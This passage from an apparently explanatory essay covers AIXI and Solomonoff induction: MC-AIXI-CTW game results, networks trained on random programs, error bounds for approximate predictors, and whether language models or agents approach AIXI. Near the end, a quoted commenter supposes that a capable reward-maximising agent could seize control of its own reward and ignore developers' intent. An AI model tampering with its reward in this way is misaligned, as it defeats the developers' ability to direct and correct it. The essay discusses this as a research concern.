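where T is the number of simulations that have passed through this history, Tₐ is the number that then took action a, and C is a constant. Suppose C = 1 and the agent has tried one action 90 times and another 10 times. The second term is then about 0.23 for the first action and 0.68 for the other, so the agent tries the neglected action next unless its average is at least 0.45 lower. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to the values that an exhaustive search with the same mixture would give.

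Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small games without telling it the rules. The table shows the resources the agent needed for near-optimal play and its average reward per cycle. The last column gives the reward for a simpler planner that averages random continuations of each action without building a tree.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Reward | Reward, simpler planner |
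|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to play scissors until rock beats it, then play paper once. This earns an average of 0.25 per round, as the agent did. In Extended Tiger, the agent has to listen for a tiger while sitting, then stand up and open the door without the tiger behind it. The tree search helps most here because the reward depends on taking several steps in the right order.

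The largest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. Looking four cycles ahead involves about 4.7 × 10²¹ combinations of actions and observations, and the agent sampled 500 futures per action during training. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

The agent's theoretical guarantee is much narrower than AIXI's. Its forecasts converge if a fixed rule determines the next percept from a limited number of recent cycles and the context is long enough to cover them. The total squared error then grows only logarithmically with time. If the agent can also always recover from mistakes, Veness and colleagues argue that its average reward can come arbitrarily close to the best possible, though they concede the argument is not completely rigorous.

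A hidden counter, like the one in the two-button machine, violates the first condition. Each cycle of that machine takes three bits, one each for the button, lamp and coin, so a 96-bit context covers only 32 cycles. After 32 presses of R, the agent can no longer tell whether L will pay. Veness and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound.

The short horizon also weakens exploration. MC-AIXI-CTW planned only 2 to 12 cycles ahead in these games, so its planning favoured exploration only if the information would increase its reward within that time. Its designers therefore made it act at random in 90% to 99.99% of cycles at the start of training and less often later.

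*A Model-Free Universal AI* compares MC-AIXI-CTW with AIQI-CTW, a computable version of AIQI that uses CTW to forecast rewards and needs no tree search. AIQI-CTW did better with the same computing time on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the grid. But MC-AIXI-CTW had only 200 simulations per action in rock-paper-scissors and 40 on the grid, far fewer than in the table above. The comparison shows that planning takes a lot of computation, but not that AIQI-CTW plays better when both agents have enough time. Trees with a limited context may lack the grain of truth that AIQI's optimality theorem requires.

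### Neural networks trained on random programs

A neural network can also learn to imitate the universal mixture from examples. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it has read.

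This works because training minimises log loss. If 70% of the training sequences that begin with x continue with a 1, forecasting a 1 with probability 0.7 gives the lowest average loss. The best possible network therefore reproduces the frequencies in its training data. When the data are the outputs of random programs, these frequencies are the universal prior. Grau-Moya and colleagues stop counting the loss where an output ends, so the network learns the normalised version of M.

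Some programs never stop, so the training data need limits. Each program has at most L bits, runs for at most s steps and outputs at most n symbols. The network's target is therefore a computable version of M, which approaches M only as all three limits grow. Even for fixed limits, the network reaches this target only if it can represent the target and training finds the right parameters. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

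Most random programs do nothing interesting. In the programming language used for the experiments, drawing programs from a different distribution made interesting ones 137 times as common. The resulting prior is still universal under mild conditions, by a theorem similar to Sterkenburg's result about biased coins, although it corresponds to a different reference machine.

To check the method, Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on sequences from random context trees, for which CTW is the optimal predictor. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 symbols, the largest Transformers (the type of network used in most language models) and the largest LSTMs (an older type that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory) matched CTW. Smaller networks did worse. Training can therefore produce a nearly exact Bayesian mixture, at least for a class of simple sources.

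Forecasts for the data from universal machines cannot be checked this way in practice, because computing the exact forecasts would require running every program within the limits. Larger networks again did better, and large Transformers trained on these data also performed well on other tasks. These results suggest that the networks learned reusable patterns, but they do not measure how close the networks came to M.

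*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that an ideal learner of such data would need a prior over universal priors, and that this learner is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's.

### What a small average error can hide

A predictor can be very close to the mixture on average and still fail badly on particular sources. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor ρ whose expected total log loss, on sequences drawn from the mixture, exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. For a source μ with prior weight w, they prove that the total squared error of ρ is at most about

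1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

Here the error counts both possible symbols at each step. For w = 2^(−20) and η = 0.01, the limit is about 11,500, compared with 13.9 for the exact mixture. For a source with weight 2^(−100), the term η/w is about 10²⁸.

Li and Teng show that errors of this size can occur. Suppose a source always prints the same sequence, and the mixture gives some prefix of it a probability of 2^(−20). Suppose also that the predictor is changed to give each symbol a probability of 1/2 for the 10,485 steps after that prefix. Only about one in a million sequences from the mixture begins this way, so the change adds at most 0.01 bits to the average loss. But the source always produces that prefix, so the predictor's total error on this source is more than 5,200.

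The extra error, averaged over all sources by their prior weights, is only of order η. A low average training loss is therefore compatible with very poor forecasts for rare sources. M's guarantee for those sources comes from dominance, which is a much stronger condition than a small average loss.

If η is finite, the bound is finite for every source in the mixture, and the predictor's forecasts converge. For the full universal mixture and endless sequences, however, every computable predictor has an infinite η. Otherwise its forecasts would converge on every computable sequence, including the one the diagonal argument constructs to defeat it. The theorem can therefore apply to real networks only for sequences of limited length or for a smaller class of sources. Even then, η can be large because it is a total over the whole sequence. A network that loses an extra 0.001 bits per symbol has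 an η of 1,000 bits over a million symbols.

### Language models as universal predictors

Developers first train large language models to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Because this training minimises log loss, *From AGI to ASI* suggests viewing it as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. Larger models trained on broader data should learn to recognise more of the patterns that a program can produce.

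GPT-3 and even untrained language models assign higher probability to simpler number sequences, which gives this view some support. Goldblum and colleagues measured the complexity of the sequences in simple languages of arithmetic expressions. GPT-3's probability of generating a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, much as the weight 2^(−K) does, and more capable versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. But these languages are far simpler than a universal machine, and the experiment does not show that a model can find every pattern that a short program can generate.

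Researchers can also test how well a model compresses data, but they have to count the size of the model. Goldblum and colleagues bound the complexity of n labels, per label, by roughly

(average loss in bits) + (length of the model's program in bits)/n.

Suppose a model with a million-bit program reduces the loss on binary labels from 1 bit to 0.5 bits per label. Counting the program, the code length for a million labels is 1.5 bits per label, so the model has not compressed the data. For 100 million labels, it is 0.51. Prequential codes leave out the trained model, because the receiver can train its own copy. With either kind of code, the length is only an upper bound on the data's complexity. No general method can prove that the shortest program isn't much shorter, so compression alone cannot show that a model is close to M.

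Language models also differ from Solomonoff's predictor in ways that more compression would not remove. M uses the complete history, but a language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so a hidden counter can make its predictions fail, as it does with a context tree. Notes kept outside the model can help, but only if the model recorded the right information while it could still read it.

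The prior also differs, because a source's weight depends on how often similar text appears in the training data rather than on the length of its program. Li and Teng show that if no task becomes more than C times as common after training as it was during training, the average error is at most of the order of log C + Cη. If a family of tasks made up one millionth of the training data but all of the later use, C is a million, and even an η of 0.01 allows an error of the order of 10,000. The bound doesn't cover tasks with no weight in training. They argue that this is a reason to add synthetic data for rare but important tasks, possibly including the output of random programs.

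By the diagonal argument, no computable predictor can make forecasts that converge on every computable source, so no language model can. The claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction is therefore best understood as a claim that they are getting closer to it. This is plausible for sources that resemble the training data, but it doesn't give language models Solomonoff's error bounds.

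### Whether practical agents approach AIXI

*From AGI to ASI* treats AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence, because no agent can have a higher Legg–Hutter score for the same prior. It describes algorithms that approach AIXI as more computing power becomes available, but calls them "still impractical". Brute-force versions need resources that grow very rapidly to make steady gains in intelligence. The paper acknowledges that modern AI has not developed mainly from this theory.

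But the report does describe a possible route from language models to something like AIXI. A large model would supply the predictions, and a separate planning procedure would use them to choose actions, much as tree search uses CTW in MC-AIXI-CTW. According to the report, it is an open question whether current agent software or reinforcement learning already provides such planning. The report lists continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as weaknesses of current models, and describes the case for this route as incomplete and inconclusive.

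The founders of AIXI Labs, an AI safety research organisation, write in its founding announcement that they believe agents that keep learning and pursue long-term rewards "converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. They add that this claim needs to be more rigorous, and that they do not know how closely or by what path such agents would approach AIXI. Their other open questions include how limits on computation affect the preference for simplicity and how an agent should reason about itself as it improves.

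The founders also have a reason for studying AIXI that does not depend on convergence. Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that agents can recover from any mistake, as the reward argument for MC-AIXI-CTW does, but AIXI's environments include traps. The founders consider learning to avoid these traps central to making advanced AI safe. One of them therefore provisionally defends AIXI as the simplest model that captures the problem, even if no real system comes close to it.

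A commenter replying on the same page finds it plausible that someone could define a series of agents that approach AIXI. But the commenter sees little reason to expect this of the systems that companies train, because AIXI solves a different problem. AIXI treats reward as the goal, whereas developers use it to signal the behaviour they want. The difference hardly matters for a game-playing agent that is too weak to tamper with its score. A more capable agent that maximises reward over its whole history could take control of the reward and ignore what the developers meant by it.

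According to the commenter, developers avoid much of this problem by training a model on text first and then rewarding it for separate, limited tasks. People can judge the results of such tasks fairly easily, so companies have a reason to keep the method. The commenter accepts that the method may not last, but expects any replacement to succeed only if it also conveys what people want. This is a good objection to the idea that greater capability alone leads to AIXI. But it depends on how companies train their systems, so it does not rule out AIXI-like agents if companies start rewarding long-term results.

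In a later comment, AIXI Labs calls language models the best known approximation of AIXI, but says it would, if anything, advise against training them to be more like AIXI. These positions are compatible if the comparison is mainly about prediction, since a language model can predict well without maximising reward over its lifetime.

The founders' claim is also too vague if it refers only to "some version of AIXI", because with a finite lifetime and a suitable prior, even an agent that always presses the same button behaves like a version of AIXI. To test the claim, researchers would have to specify the prior in advance and measure whether more capable agents make choices closer to those of AIXI with that prior.
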